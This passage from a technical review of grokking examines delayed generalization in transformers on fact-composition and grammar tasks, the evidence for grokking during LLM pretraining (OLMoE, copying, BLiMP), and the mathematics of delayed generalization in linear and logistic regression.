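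They then trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch for up to about 300,000 steps. Its accuracy on out-of-distribution comparison questions kept improving after it had fit the training set, eventually reaching 96%. A network trained on the original data reached 59%, little better than guessing on yes-or-no questions. On chained questions, the transformer reached 93% in-distribution but only 7% out-of-distribution, with no late improvement. Wang and colleagues found the same split between comparing and chaining with invented facts.

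The results support that earlier finding, but they are weak evidence that grokking occurs with real-world data. More than 99% of the comparison questions were synthetic, and some of the generated facts were false. Abramov and colleagues argue that false facts can help, because they make the network rely on how the facts connect. The reported scores come from the best of three runs. Each fact was also reduced to two names and a relation. When the network was given full Wikipedia-style paragraphs instead, the out-of-distribution gains were modest.

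Zhang and colleagues also trained their shared-layer transformer on natural-language questions, rather than invented symbols, using facts from the public database Wikidata. The network scored 79% when only the second fact was isolated and 66% when both were. These final scores are evidence that it can combine real facts, but they don't show whether that ability appeared after a delay.

### The same curve without the circuit

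In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use experiments on the same two-hop task to challenge the view that a late rise in test accuracy is a sign that a network has found a general method. They used only transformers with shared layers and warn that their findings may not extend to standard transformers. They also measured grokking on questions about isolated facts, whereas Wang and colleagues' main result concerns new combinations of ordinary facts.

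With the usual training data, the network fit the training set at around step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, it became possible to read the bridge entity from the network's middle layers. The network's answers became reliable only after about a million steps.

They then added training questions that paired each isolated fact with ordinary facts, placing the isolated fact first in some questions and second in others. The network learned to combine the formerly isolated facts within 300,000 steps, and whenever it answered correctly, the bridge entity was readable in its middle layers. He and colleagues conclude that grokked and non-grokked networks follow the same reasoning path. On their account, the path forms early for ordinary facts, and the long delay is the time needed to bring isolated facts into it. If so, long training substitutes for missing data, and a developer with enough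 two-hop examples gains nothing by training longer.

In another experiment, they added only the questions whose second fact was isolated. Test accuracy again rose late, but the network answered correctly without a readable bridge entity in its middle layers. He and colleagues call this "fake grokking". It still counts as grokking by the three criteria used here, which concern only performance. The result is a good reason not to infer a particular circuit from the shape of an accuracy curve.

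These comparisons are only as reliable as the logit lens. Ye and colleagues could read off the bridge entity long before their network used it properly, so two networks with readable bridge entities may still work differently. A network might also represent the bridge entity in a form that the logit lens can't translate, in which case He and colleagues would wrongly count it as having no circuit.

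Their tests with new facts are therefore stronger evidence. They trained the finished networks further on 2,000 new facts, mixed with 8,000 old ones to limit forgetting. The naturally grokked network and the one with full two-hop examples could both quickly answer questions in which a new fact came first. They did equally well, which supports the claim that they work in the same way. The "fake grokked" network memorized the new facts but did not learn to combine them, so it seems to lack something the other two have.

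Even the better networks failed when a new fact came second, although the bridge entity could often be read from their activations. To succeed, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples. So even with shared layers, grokking did not produce a rule the networks could immediately apply to any pair of facts.

### Sentence structure

The grammar experiments concern a different kind of delayed generalization. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on tasks that either of two rules can solve, then tested which rule the networks had learned.

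In one task, the network turns a statement into a question. For "The cats will chase the dogs that can swim", it has to move "will" to the front. A linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, and a hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules work for this sentence and for every example in the training set. They give different results for a sentence like "The cats that can swim will sleep". The hierarchical rule correctly gives "Will the cats that can swim sleep?", and the linear rule gives "Can the cats that swim will sleep?" The out-of-distribution test consists only of such sentences.

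The second task works the same way, but the network changes past-tense verbs to the present. The verb has to agree with its subject, while a linear rule would make it agree with the nearest noun. In the third task, the network has to close nested brackets in the right order, and the test uses nesting patterns that are absent from the training set.

Murty and colleagues trained each network for 300,000 steps, or 400,000 for brackets. On all three tasks, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of sentence or bracket string kept improving long after accuracy on familiar kinds had levelled off. On questions, average accuracy on unfamiliar sentences over ten random seeds rose from under 40%, when accuracy on familiar sentences peaked, to almost 90% at the end of training. On verb tenses, it rose from under 50% to almost 80%. Earlier researchers had concluded that ordinary transformers fail these tests, and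 Murty and colleagues attribute that conclusion mainly to stopping training too early.

They call the pattern structural grokking. On the two English tasks, networks of intermediate depth succeeded most often, while the shallowest and deepest ones rarely or never did. The weight norm grew during training at every depth, so a shrinking norm can't explain the late success. Resemblance to a tree, in which words combine into phrases and phrases into sentences, was a better indicator. The networks' computation was most tree-like at the depths that generalized best.

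The networks in Murty and colleagues' paper soon did well on new sentences of the kind they were trained on, which memorizing the training set would not allow. The paper's description of the change as one from memorization to generalization therefore doesn't fit its results well. The second criterion holds only if the new kind of sentence replaces the ordinary test set.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) describes structural grokking more convincingly. It argues that a network moves from one general rule to another, and that the training data determine which rule it adopts. Qin and colleagues trained 50 networks, each with a different random seed, on several versions of the question task. Every network reached 100% accuracy on familiar sentences, but results on the new kind of sentence differed sharply.

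Centre embedding was the important factor. In a centre-embedded sentence, a clause interrupts the main clause, as "that can swim" does in "The cats that can swim will sleep". The training questions can't include such sentences, since the two rules disagree on them, but the training set also contains statements that the network only has to copy. All 50 networks failed to learn the hierarchical rule when none of these statements had a centre-embedded clause, but the networks strongly favoured it when every statement had one.

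Many runs trained on a mixture of sentence types never settled. Their out-of-distribution accuracy swung up and down during training, while their accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. The runs that settled ended at either 100% or 0% out-of-distribution accuracy, depending on which rule the network had learned. Low out-of-distribution accuracy can therefore mean that a network is consistently applying the wrong rule rather than memorizing its examples.

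Qin and colleagues conclude that the delay in structural grokking comes from competition between parts of the training data that favour different rules. Without that competition, they say, a network adopts one rule immediately. They suspect something similar happens in ordinary grokking, with memorization as one of the competitors. In their experiments, networks memorized when the copied statements had fewer than five distinct sentence structures, and reliably adopted a general rule when they had at least 50. Between those numbers, training was unstable, and they suggest that grokking could arise there.

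## Does grokking occur while large language models are pretrained?

Researchers have not yet shown that grokking in the strict sense occurs while a large language model is pretrained. They have found that some abilities, such as copying from earlier text, appear later than the training loss would suggest. The most ambitious claim is about OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model, but much of the evidence for it follows from how the researchers sorted their data.

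### Why pretraining is hard to test

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The loss on a passage, ℓ(θ) for a model with weights θ, is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the passage's actual tokens.

A network learning modular arithmetic sees the same equations thousands of times and can memorize them, whereas a language model traditionally sees most of its text about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) point out in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* that a language model's loss on a passage can become low before the model has reached that passage. The low loss is then a form of generalization from other text.

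A large model also has too little capacity to memorize all of its training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on random strings, which have no patterns to generalize, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size whose training text takes up around 7 terabytes, about 2,000 times as much.

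A model may forget what it memorizes from a single reading. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a 100-million-parameter model on web text without repetition, then compared its loss on passages it had seen with its loss on new ones. The advantage on seen passages largely disappeared after another 1 to 5 billion tokens of training. They suspect that larger models forget more slowly, but have not tested this.

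There is no natural test set either. Developers usually judge a language model by benchmarks, such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, which are different tasks from predicting web text. Grokking requires a gap between training and test performance on the same task. If the loss levels off and the model's mathematics scores rise later, the model may just have learned one task before another. The training text is also very mixed, so the loss may level off early for one kind of text while still falling for another.

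These difficulties may explain why Jeffares and van der Schaar wrote in 2025 that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed. The difficulties also make it easy to use the word for something else. Morris and colleagues say that "grokking" begins when a model's capacity fills up, but they compare models trained on datasets of different sizes. Models trained on more text than they could store did better on new text, a result that does not involve a delay during training.

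### "Local" grokking in OLMoE

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains 64 small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that chooses eight of them for each token. Its developers published checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), and Li and colleagues examined ten of them, evenly spaced between steps 5,000 and 1.1 million.

They tested four domains: mathematics, code, commonsense questions and organic chemistry. For each, they took 10,000 passages from the model's training data and 10,000 benchmark items. They removed the 10% of benchmark items that the model seemed most likely to have seen in training. They briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint before giving it the benchmarks, because the raw checkpoints were poor at following instructions.

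They count a training passage as memorized from step t* if, at every checkpoint t from t* onwards,

ℓ(θₜ) ≤ ε and |ℓ(θₜ) − ℓ(θ_T)| ≤ δ

where T is the final checkpoint. The loss therefore has to be low and has to stay close to its final value. They set δ to 0.05 and chose ε separately for each domain, so that 20–25% of the passages would count as memorized before the final checkpoint.

The model memorized different passages at very different times. Its benchmark performance was unstable at first and began to improve steadily only after it had memorized many passages. Mathematics and code required many more than the other two domains. Li and colleagues conclude that "global" grokking, in which a model memorizes most of its training data together and later improves on most test items together, cannot be found in language-model pretraining. They looked instead for "local" grokking in small groups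 of related data.

To do so, they grouped the training passages by the step at which the model memorized them, and the benchmark items by the step from which the model answered them reliably, with at most one later mistake. They then used a separate language model to turn every passage and item into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated the average similarity between each training group and each benchmark group. Finally, a standard matching algorithm paired the groups one-to-one to maximize total similarity.

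The published version of the paper, *Grokking in Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2026), gives the steps for four pairs in mathematics:

| Training passages memorized from step | Matched test items reliably correct from step | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

In each pair, the loss on the training passages stays flat for a long time before accuracy on the test items rises sharply. The delay is longer for passages that the model memorized later, which Li and colleagues consider harder.

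### How much of the jump comes from the grouping?

The method of grouping would produce much of this pattern whatever the model had learned. (This criticism is an inference from the published method, not the result of a new experiment.)

The way Li and colleagues selected the data determines the shape of both curves. They put a passage in the training group for a given step only if its loss stays within 0.05 of its final value from that step on, so the group's loss has to be flat from then on. They put a test item in the group for step 615,000, for example, only if the model answers it correctly then and almost always afterwards. The model must also have got it wrong at the previous checkpoint, or the item would belong to an earlier group. Accuracy in the group therefore has to jump from zero to 100% between those two checkpoints, even if the model's overall score rose gradually.

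Coin tosses show the same effect. Suppose 10,000 people each toss a coin ten times, and we group them by the toss that starts their final run of heads. About 156 of them will get tails on the fifth toss and heads on every later toss. As a group, they average about 50% heads on the first four tosses, zero on the fifth and 100% from the sixth onwards, although nobody has learned anything.

A model rarely solves a hard mathematics problem by luck, unlike the coin tossers, so accuracy in a test group can also stay low for a long time before the jump. But this only means that the model learned some problems late in training, as any steadily improving model would.

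The length of the delay depends on the pairing. Passages memorized at the first checkpoint cannot have a negative delay, because their test items could not have become reliable any earlier. If every checkpoint had one training group and one test group, the delays across all the pairs would add up to zero, so long delays for early groups would mean negative delays for some later ones. The four pairs in the table are the four earliest training groups. Li and colleagues reasonably concentrated on early groups because these leave more checkpoints to study afterwards, but this choice also favours positive delays.

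This bias does not explain why the delays get longer down the table, because random pairing would tend to give later training groups shorter delays. The lengthening is some evidence of a real relationship, but it comes from four pairs in one domain. Shuffling the pairs many times would be a useful control, showing how often the same pattern appears by chance.

"Memorized" also overstates how well the model knew the training passages. In a robustness check on chemistry, Li and colleagues used values of ε from 1.5 to 2.0. A loss of 2.0 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%, far lower than if it knew the passage by heart. At step 5,000, the model had completed less than 0.5% of its training, so if the text was in random order, it had probably not yet seen most of the passages that count as memorized at that step.

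Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, raise two further objections. One is that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the late gains may not come from pretraining alone. For mathematics, the fine-tuning was three passes through a set of problems, and a later checkpoint might learn more from them. Li and colleagues repeated the commonsense tests with a larger fine-tuning adapter (the small set of added weights that fine-tuning trains) and got similar results, but that doesn't show what would happen without fine-tuning.

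The other objection is that they defined grokking by the training loss. They held out no examples of the task the model was supposedly fitting, so they could not measure a gap between training and test performance.

Zhao treats a sharp change in a plotted score as evidence of a real change in the model only after ruling out measurement artifacts, and the local jumps do not meet that standard.

### Expert pathways

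Li and colleagues also looked for changes inside the model that might explain late improvement. A mixture-of-experts model is convenient for this because the router's choices show which parts of the network handle each passage.

They call this record a pathway. At each layer, they rank the experts by average routing weight over the passage and select from the top until the combined weight exceeds 0.7. They write the selected experts as a string, layer by layer. The distance between two pathways is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other.

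Early in training, most passages took nearly identical routes. The routes diverged as the model memorized passages, then became more alike again within each domain, although the loss on those passages was no longer changing. This late convergence happened mostly in the early layers, while the routes moved further apart in the last layer. Li and colleagues interpret the convergence as the model learning computations that related passages can share. The change was small, since the average distance between routes across all domains stayed between roughly 525 and 555 edits.

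Their other measure, pathway consistency, concerns a single passage. They represent the experts chosen at layer l by a weighted average vector eₗ and compare neighbouring layers:

C = 1 − (1/(L−1)) Σₗ [cos(eₗ, eₗ₊₁) / maxₗ cos(eₗ, eₗ₊₁)]

where L is the number of layers and the cosine is highest when two vectors point the same way. As printed, a higher C means more erratic routing, and the paper says so. Yet it also reports that consistency rises during training and goes with higher accuracy. Either the formula has the wrong sign or routing becomes less smooth as the model improves.

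Both measures correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy, from −0.93 to −0.98 for pathway distance and from 0.92 to 0.99 for consistency. Training loss was a much less reliable predictor. But these correlations come from ten checkpoints at most, and from fewer after Li and colleagues excluded those before accuracy began its sustained rise. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly over so few points.

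Some of their checks are more informative. Distances between mathematics passages and code passages did not steadily decline, so the convergence within domains is probably not a side effect of a general change in routing. They also trained a much smaller mixture-of-experts model, with 55 million parameters, and tested it without fine-tuning. Its pathways changed in the same way and again tracked accuracy. The fine-tuning objection therefore doesn't undermine the link between pathways and accuracy, but it still applies to the delays in OLMoE.

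They support their interpretation with a theorem that limits the error of a one-layer mixture-of-experts model. The limit depends on the effective dimension,

d = Σᵢ μᵢ / (μᵢ + c)

where c is a constant that sets the strength of regularization and the μᵢ are the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between training inputs. Two inputs count as similar if the router sends them to the same experts and those experts treat them alike. Roughly, d is the number of independent directions in which the model can adjust to its data, and a smaller d gives a lower limit on the error. However, the theorem assumes that the router never changes. It can relate a given routing pattern to generalization, but it can't explain why routing changes during training or why the change comes late.

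### Grammar in the first 2,000 steps

Muckatira and colleagues created rough equivalents of a training set and a test set for a single ability. They used BLiMP, a collection of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

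For each pair, they identified the shortest phrase that contains the contrast, here "this sketch" or "this sketches". If either version appeared word for word in the text the model trained on, the pair was "exposed". Otherwise, it was "unexposed". They then trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps, testing them every 100 steps. They measured the lag as

Δt = t_unexposed − t_exposed

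where each t is the first checkpoint at which accuracy on that group reaches 80%.

A lag could arise by chance, especially when one group is small. As a control, they split the same sentence pairs at random into two groups of the original sizes, repeated this 1,000 times and counted how often the lag between the random groups was at least as long as the real one. The table gives the results for the 60-million-parameter model, which they trained with three random seeds.

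| Grammatical phenomenon | Lag in steps, by seed | Seeds with a significant lag |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement 1 | 500, 200, 100 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner–noun agreement 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement 1 | 500, 300, 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement 2 | 300, 900 (one seed never reached 80%) | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | 500, 600, 500 | 3 of 3 |
| "There is" with raising verbs | 500, 400, 400 | 3 of 3 |

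Five of the six phenomena had a significant lag in at least two seeds. Exposed pairs generally came first in both the larger and smaller models.

The six came from 67 BLiMP datasets. Muckatira and colleagues excluded those that the model learned too early or never learned well, those without a suitable short phrase and those with too few exposed pairs. None of these rules required the model to learn exposed pairs first, so the selection did not create the lag. But because of the selection, the result is weak evidence of how common such lags are across English grammar.

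The control rules out group size as an explanation, but not word frequency. A phrase that appears word for word in about 200 million tokens probably consists of common words, and a model early in training may handle sentences with common words better whether or not it has seen the phrase. Random groups matched for the frequency of individual words would be a better test. The definition of exposure also covers the whole 2,000 steps, so a pair can count as exposed even if its phrase first appeared after the model had learned to judge it correctly.

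Even if exposure causes the lag, these are not strict cases of grokking. The model had not fit its training data, since the training loss was still falling steeply, from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.00 at step 2,000. The lag was also short compared with the training that preceded it. On "there is" sentences, unexposed pairs typically reached 80% at around step 1,100, 400 to 500 steps after the exposed ones. None of the lags reached the 1,000 steps that Liu, Kitouni and colleagues required for grokking in their early work on arithmetic. Muckatira and colleagues call the effect an analogue of grokking and contrast it with the prolonged gap in the original experiments.

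For each sentence pair, they subtracted the model's hidden state for the unacceptable sentence from its hidden state for the acceptable one, then estimated how many independent directions these differences covered. The number was higher after the model generalized than at step 100. By contrast, feature rank fell as test accuracy rose in the deep digit networks that Fan and colleagues studied. The two measures are not the same, but late generalization clearly does not always come with a falling rank.

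### Copying from context

Copying is a stronger candidate for grokking because the delay is longer. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a 162-million-parameter model on 40 billion tokens. At regular intervals, they gave it 50 strings of random tokens, followed by the start of one of those strings, and checked whether it could copy the rest.

The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy was still low at 10 billion and rose sharply at 15 billion. When Lv and colleagues halved or doubled the batch size (the amount of text processed at each step), the model still learned to copy after about 38,000 steps, even though it had read half or twice as much text by then. The training loss depended instead on the amount of text read.

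Lv and colleagues traced copying to induction heads, a well-known transformer circuit. If the text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head finds the "B" that followed the first "A" and makes the model more likely to produce it again. It depends on an earlier layer that passes information about each token to the position after it. These heads developed in shallower layers before deeper ones, which they compare with the late growth of the second lookup in networks trained on invented facts.

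Regularization helped, as it often does in grokking. With 10% dropout in the attention layers, the surge came after 10 billion tokens instead of 15 billion, and both dropout and weight decay improved the final accuracy.

Lv and colleagues acknowledge that the training loss measures language modelling in general, while their test measures copying. For a closer comparison, they tracked how much the model's predictions on ordinary text benefit from earlier context. This benefit levelled off after about 1.85 billion tokens, and the surge in copying came after roughly eight times as much training. They infer that the model had finished learning to copy in its training text before the surge.

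That is the best evidence of a long delay during pretraining, but the inference is uncertain. Context helps a model in many ways besides copying, such as revealing the topic, so the measure could level off before the model copies well. Strings of random tokens are also unlike ordinary text, so the delay resembles the late success of small transformers on unfamiliar sentence structures, another out-of-distribution test.

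### When models see the same text many times

According to Zuo and colleagues, most language models before 2024 went through their pretraining data once, but developers now often repeat high-quality text because its supply is limited. Repetition gives a model the chance to overfit, as it did in the original grokking experiments.

Zuo and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model on 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics problems and solutions, repeated many times and mixed with different amounts of web text. Accuracy on a separate mathematics benchmark rose and then fell. It peaked after about 30 repetitions with very little web text, and after 125 to 175 repetitions with larger amounts.

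In some runs, including the one that peaked at about 30 repetitions, accuracy rose again after the decline. Zuo and colleagues say this is reminiscent of grokking, but they leave it to future work. A rise, a fall and a second rise look more like double descent. Their benchmark problems were new to the model, but they also differed from the repeated problems in other ways. If Zuo and colleagues had held back some problems from the repeated set as a test set, they could have compared performance on seen and unseen examples of the same task, which is difficult to do in ordinary pretraining.

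## Why can regression grok, even with a linear model?

Regression can grok because training corrects some errors much faster than others, and the slowest ones may barely affect the training loss while making up most of the test loss. The test loss can then fall long after the training loss does. This delay doesn't require a deep network or learned features, so it can occur even in a linear model, which only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. But a linear model's test loss usually falls smoothly, and the sudden jump in some published curves comes from converting that loss into an accuracy score.

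### Errors that shrink at different speeds

In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) worked out the whole course of training for a linear model. A "teacher", a fixed linear model with random weights T, supplies the correct answers, and a "student" with weights S learns to match them. Let D = S − T. The student's error on an input x is then D·x, and the training loss is the average of (D·x)² over the training set.

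They used gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The calculation becomes simple if we split D into components along the eigenvectors of the training inputs' covariance matrix, because each component then changes independently of the others. Suppose the training inputs have variance ν along one of these directions, and the student's weights are off by e in that direction. With time measured in units that absorb the learning rate,

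de/dt = −νe, so e(t) = e(0) exp(−νt)

Adding up all the directions gives the two losses:

training loss = Σ ν e(0)² exp(−2νt)

test loss = Σ e(0)² exp(−2νt)

In this setup, new inputs have variance 1 in every direction, so the test loss has no factor of ν. When ν is small, the training inputs barely vary in the corresponding direction, so an error there adds little to the training loss. The gradient is weak for the same reason, so the error takes a long time to shrink.

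Take a model with just two directions, ν = 1 and ν = 0.01, and an initial error of 1 in each:

| Time | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 2.00 |
| 2.3 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| 23 | 0.006 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.14 |
| 196 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

The training loss reaches 0.02 at time 2.3, and the test loss reaches it at time 196, about 85 times later. The same process removes the error in the first direction almost at once and the error in the second over the rest of that time. The test loss falls throughout, but it seems to level off and then drop when plotted on a logarithmic time axis, as is usual in papers on grokking.

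In Levi and colleagues' model, small variances arise by chance. The inputs come from a distribution with equal variance in every direction, but in a finite sample the variances differ. How much they differ depends on r, the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. For large samples, the variances lie between (1 − √r)² and (1 + √r)², according to random matrix theory. At r = 0.1, this range is 0.47 to 1.7, so the model learns every direction at a similar speed. At r = 0.9, it is 0.0026 to 3.8, and the slowest direction takes over 1,000 times as long as the fastest.

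The delay therefore grows steeply as r approaches 1, where there are only as many examples as dimensions. Levi and colleagues measure it between the times at which training and test accuracy reach 95%, counting an answer as correct if its error is small enough. For a very strict definition of "small enough", they find

delay ≈ ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

where η is the learning rate. Going from r = 0.5 to r = 0.9 lengthens the delay almost 80-fold. However, fitting the training set also slows down in this limit, so a delay of many steps may still be short compared with the time the model needed to fit its data.

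The formulas also described small two-layer networks well, including one with a nonlinear activation function. If unequal speeds cause the delay in larger networks too, equalizing the speeds should shorten the delay. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) proposes a training method that adjusts the hidden layer's gradient at each step so that all of its principal directions move equally fast. This method speeds up grokking.

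### Does the jump come from the error threshold?

Regression has no natural accuracy score, so researchers sometimes make one by choosing an error threshold. Liu and colleagues did this for the teacher–student network in *Omnigrok*, with a threshold of 0.01. Levi and colleagues did the same for their linear model, where accuracy depends only on the loss L and the threshold ε for the squared error:

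accuracy = erf(√(ε/(2L)))

Here erf is the error function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Accuracy is close to zero while the loss is far above ε, and it reaches 95% when the loss has fallen to ε/4.

Putting r = 0.9, a learning rate of 0.01 and ε = 0.001 into their formulas shows how misleading this score can be. Both losses start at about 1. Training accuracy reaches 95% at around step 2,400. By then, the test loss has fallen by 98%, to 0.022, but test accuracy is only 17%, so accuracy alone would suggest that the model had mostly memorized its training data. Test accuracy doesn't reach 95% until around step 23,000.

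Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this model is "an artifact of the definition of accuracy" rather than a change from memorizing to understanding. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) makes the same objection with a single training run of a teacher–student network. The accuracy curves show grokking with some thresholds but not with others, although the network and its losses are identical. The same thing happens in Zhao's example, where accuracy jumps while probabilities rise steadily.

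The threshold also matters in experiments with large starting weights, because larger weights can lengthen the delay without changing how the model learns. In the linear model, multiplying the student's starting weights by α multiplies both losses by (1 + α²)/2, which has the same effect on accuracy as dividing the threshold by that amount. Tripling the starting weights is therefore equivalent to making the threshold five times stricter.

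The threshold did not create the delay, because the loss curves are delayed too. In the example above, the training loss falls to 0.022 by about step 140, and the test loss takes 17 times as long to reach the same value. The threshold made this gradual improvement look like failure followed by sudden success. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* argues that researchers should study the loss for this reason, and does so in its main example, polynomial regression with a two-layer network. A delay in the loss, as the paper defines it, implies a delay in accuracy, but not the other way round.

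Such a delay meets the second criterion if the test loss is still high once the model has fit its training data. The two-direction example meets it fairly clearly, since almost half of the initial test loss remains when the training loss has fallen by 98%. The r = 0.9 model is a weaker case, because its test loss is already down to about 0.2 at step 140.

### Weights that the data leave undetermined

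If a linear model has more weights than training examples, r is greater than 1 and the training inputs don't vary in some directions. In those directions ν = 0, so gradient descent never corrects the error. In Levi and colleagues' model, a share 1 − 1/r of the initial test loss therefore remains however long training runs, which is a third at r = 1.5. To generalize, the model needs something else, such as weight decay, to change the weights in those directions.

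*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) describes a linear model that learns addition from a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and starts from the weights (−1, 1). Any weights that sum to 2 fit the training example. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, so it quickly takes them to about (0, 2), where the model gives the right answer for 1 + 1 but gives 2 for 2 + 1. After that, only weight decay has much effect. It slowly moves the weights along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 towards the point with the smallest norm, (1, 1), where the model adds any two numbers correctly. The training loss becomes very low within about 10 steps, but the test loss takes a few hundred.

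Weight decay leads to the correct rule in this example because that rule happens to have the smallest weights that fit. If the task had been to double the first number and ignore the second, the training example would have been the same, and weight decay would still have led to the wrong weights, (1, 1).

#### The proof for ridge regression

Linear regression with weight decay is known as ridge regression. Xu and colleagues proved that it can grok, using gradient descent from random starting weights. They split the weights into two parts. One part lies in the directions that the training inputs span, and determines all of the model's answers on the training set. The other part, θ⊥, is at right angles to every training input. The training loss doesn't depend on θ⊥, so weight decay is the only thing that changes it:

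θ⊥ after t steps = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ × θ⊥ at the start

With their default values of η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, θ⊥ takes about 7,000 steps to halve, while the slowest error in the other part halves in roughly 150. Unlike the training inputs, new inputs have a component along θ⊥, so the random starting weights in those directions continue to distort the model's answers on them.

For any target that the model can represent exactly, they prove all three stages of grokking: the training loss falls below a small value ε early, the test loss stays above a value c ≥ ε until much later, and the test loss eventually falls below ε too. The result holds with high probability if there are enough training examples, sufficiently more weights than examples, and weak enough weight decay.

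Xu and colleagues also bound the length of the delay. For normally distributed inputs and c = ε, the last step t₁ at which the training loss is above ε and the first step t₂ at which the test loss is below it satisfy

t₁ ≤ n ln(14mσ²/ε) / (2ηκ)

t₂ ≥ ln((m − n)σ²/(8mε)) / (2.02ηλ)

where n is the number of training examples, m is the number of weights and σ² is the variance of the starting weights. The remaining symbol, κ, is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ, where Φ is the table of training inputs with one row per example. It measures how weakly the data constrain the least constrained of the directions they span.

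In their default experiment, n = 100, m = 1,000, σ² = 1 and ε = 0.01. With κ ≈ 0.47 from random matrix theory, the training loss should fall below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps, and the test loss should stay above 0.01 until at least step 12,000. Only the second bound depends on the weight decay λ, so halving λ doubles the guaranteed minimum time to generalize and hardly affects the fitting time. Larger starting weights increase both times only logarithmically, and increase the second more.

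Their experiments with ridge regression followed these bounds closely. The delay was inversely proportional to λ, and it was longer with a smaller training set, mainly because the model fit the data sooner. Adding weights made little difference.

#### How much does the model learn?

A model could pass the experiments' test for good generalization without learning anything about the target. The inputs have variance 1/m in each direction and the target weights have norm 1, so the average squared value of the target is 1/m, or 0.001. A model that always outputs zero would therefore have a test loss of 0.001, a tenth of the threshold. The experiments measure how long the effect of the model's random starting weights takes to fade. The bounds above have the same limitation, because their derivation assumes that ε is larger than the loss of always outputting zero.

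The general theorem also covers stricter thresholds, but because of the constants in its proof, it needs more than 200,000 training examples to guarantee a test loss ten times lower than that of always answering zero. A model probably needs far fewer in practice.

Xu and colleagues ran two tests on nonlinear networks. In the first, a ReLU network with 10,000 hidden neurons was trained on 100 examples to reproduce the output of a single neuron. They froze the hidden layer and trained only the output weights, so the model was still linear in its trained weights. Less weight decay again delayed the fall in test loss, and a smaller training set again sped up fitting. Larger initial weights widened the gap between training and test loss but did not make it last much longer.

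The second test used a nonlinear network with 1,000 hidden neurons and trained both layers. The delay depended on weight decay, sample size and the other settings in roughly the way the linear theory predicts. But the target was zero for every input, so the network had no rule to learn. The result is evidence that weight decay also erases random starting weights slowly in a nonlinear network, but it is much weaker evidence about networks that have to learn a rule.

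Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove a related result for a much wider class of models. When the weight decay λ is very small, training first behaves as if there were none and settles on weights that minimize the loss, at least locally. Then, after a time of order 1/λ, the weights drift in the direction that reduces their norm while keeping the loss low. This explains how a slow second phase can arise in a nonlinear model. As Xu and colleagues point out, the result doesn't prove that the first solution generalizes badly or that the later one generalizes well.

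### Linear classifiers

Classification has a natural accuracy score, so a delay there can't come from an arbitrary error threshold. In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024) found such a delay in logistic regression, which despite its name is a linear method for sorting inputs into two classes. They used no weight decay.

The data consist of two groups of points, separated along one axis and with random noise along all the others. Reversing the signs of all the coordinates in one group turns this into a problem where every point has the same label. The model's output is then S·x + b, where x contains only the noise, S is a list of weights on it, and the bias b stands for the separating axis. A perfect classifier ignores the noise and relies entirely on b.

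Its accuracy on new points depends only on how large the bias is compared with the noise term, |b|/(σ‖S‖), where σ is the strength of the noise relative to the separation. A ratio of 1 gives 84% accuracy and a ratio of 2 gives 98%. What happens to that ratio depends on r, the number of noise dimensions per training example:

- **Above r = 1/2**, there is almost certainly some direction in which the noise alone separates the training points from the origin. The model can keep lowering its training loss by exploiting it, so S and b grow together and test accuracy never reaches 100%.
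- **Below r = 1/2**, no such direction exists. S settles at a finite size while b keeps growing, and test accuracy approaches 100%.

Grokking occurs just below r = 1/2, where S settles at a very large size and b must grow even larger. But b grows only with the logarithm of the training time, so doubling it means squaring the time. If the noise is also strong, S reaches its final size quickly, and the model fits the training data long before b is large enough. Grokking requires both strong noise and an r just below 1/2. In simulations with 40,000 training points and σ = 5, the delay was significant only when r was close to 1/2.

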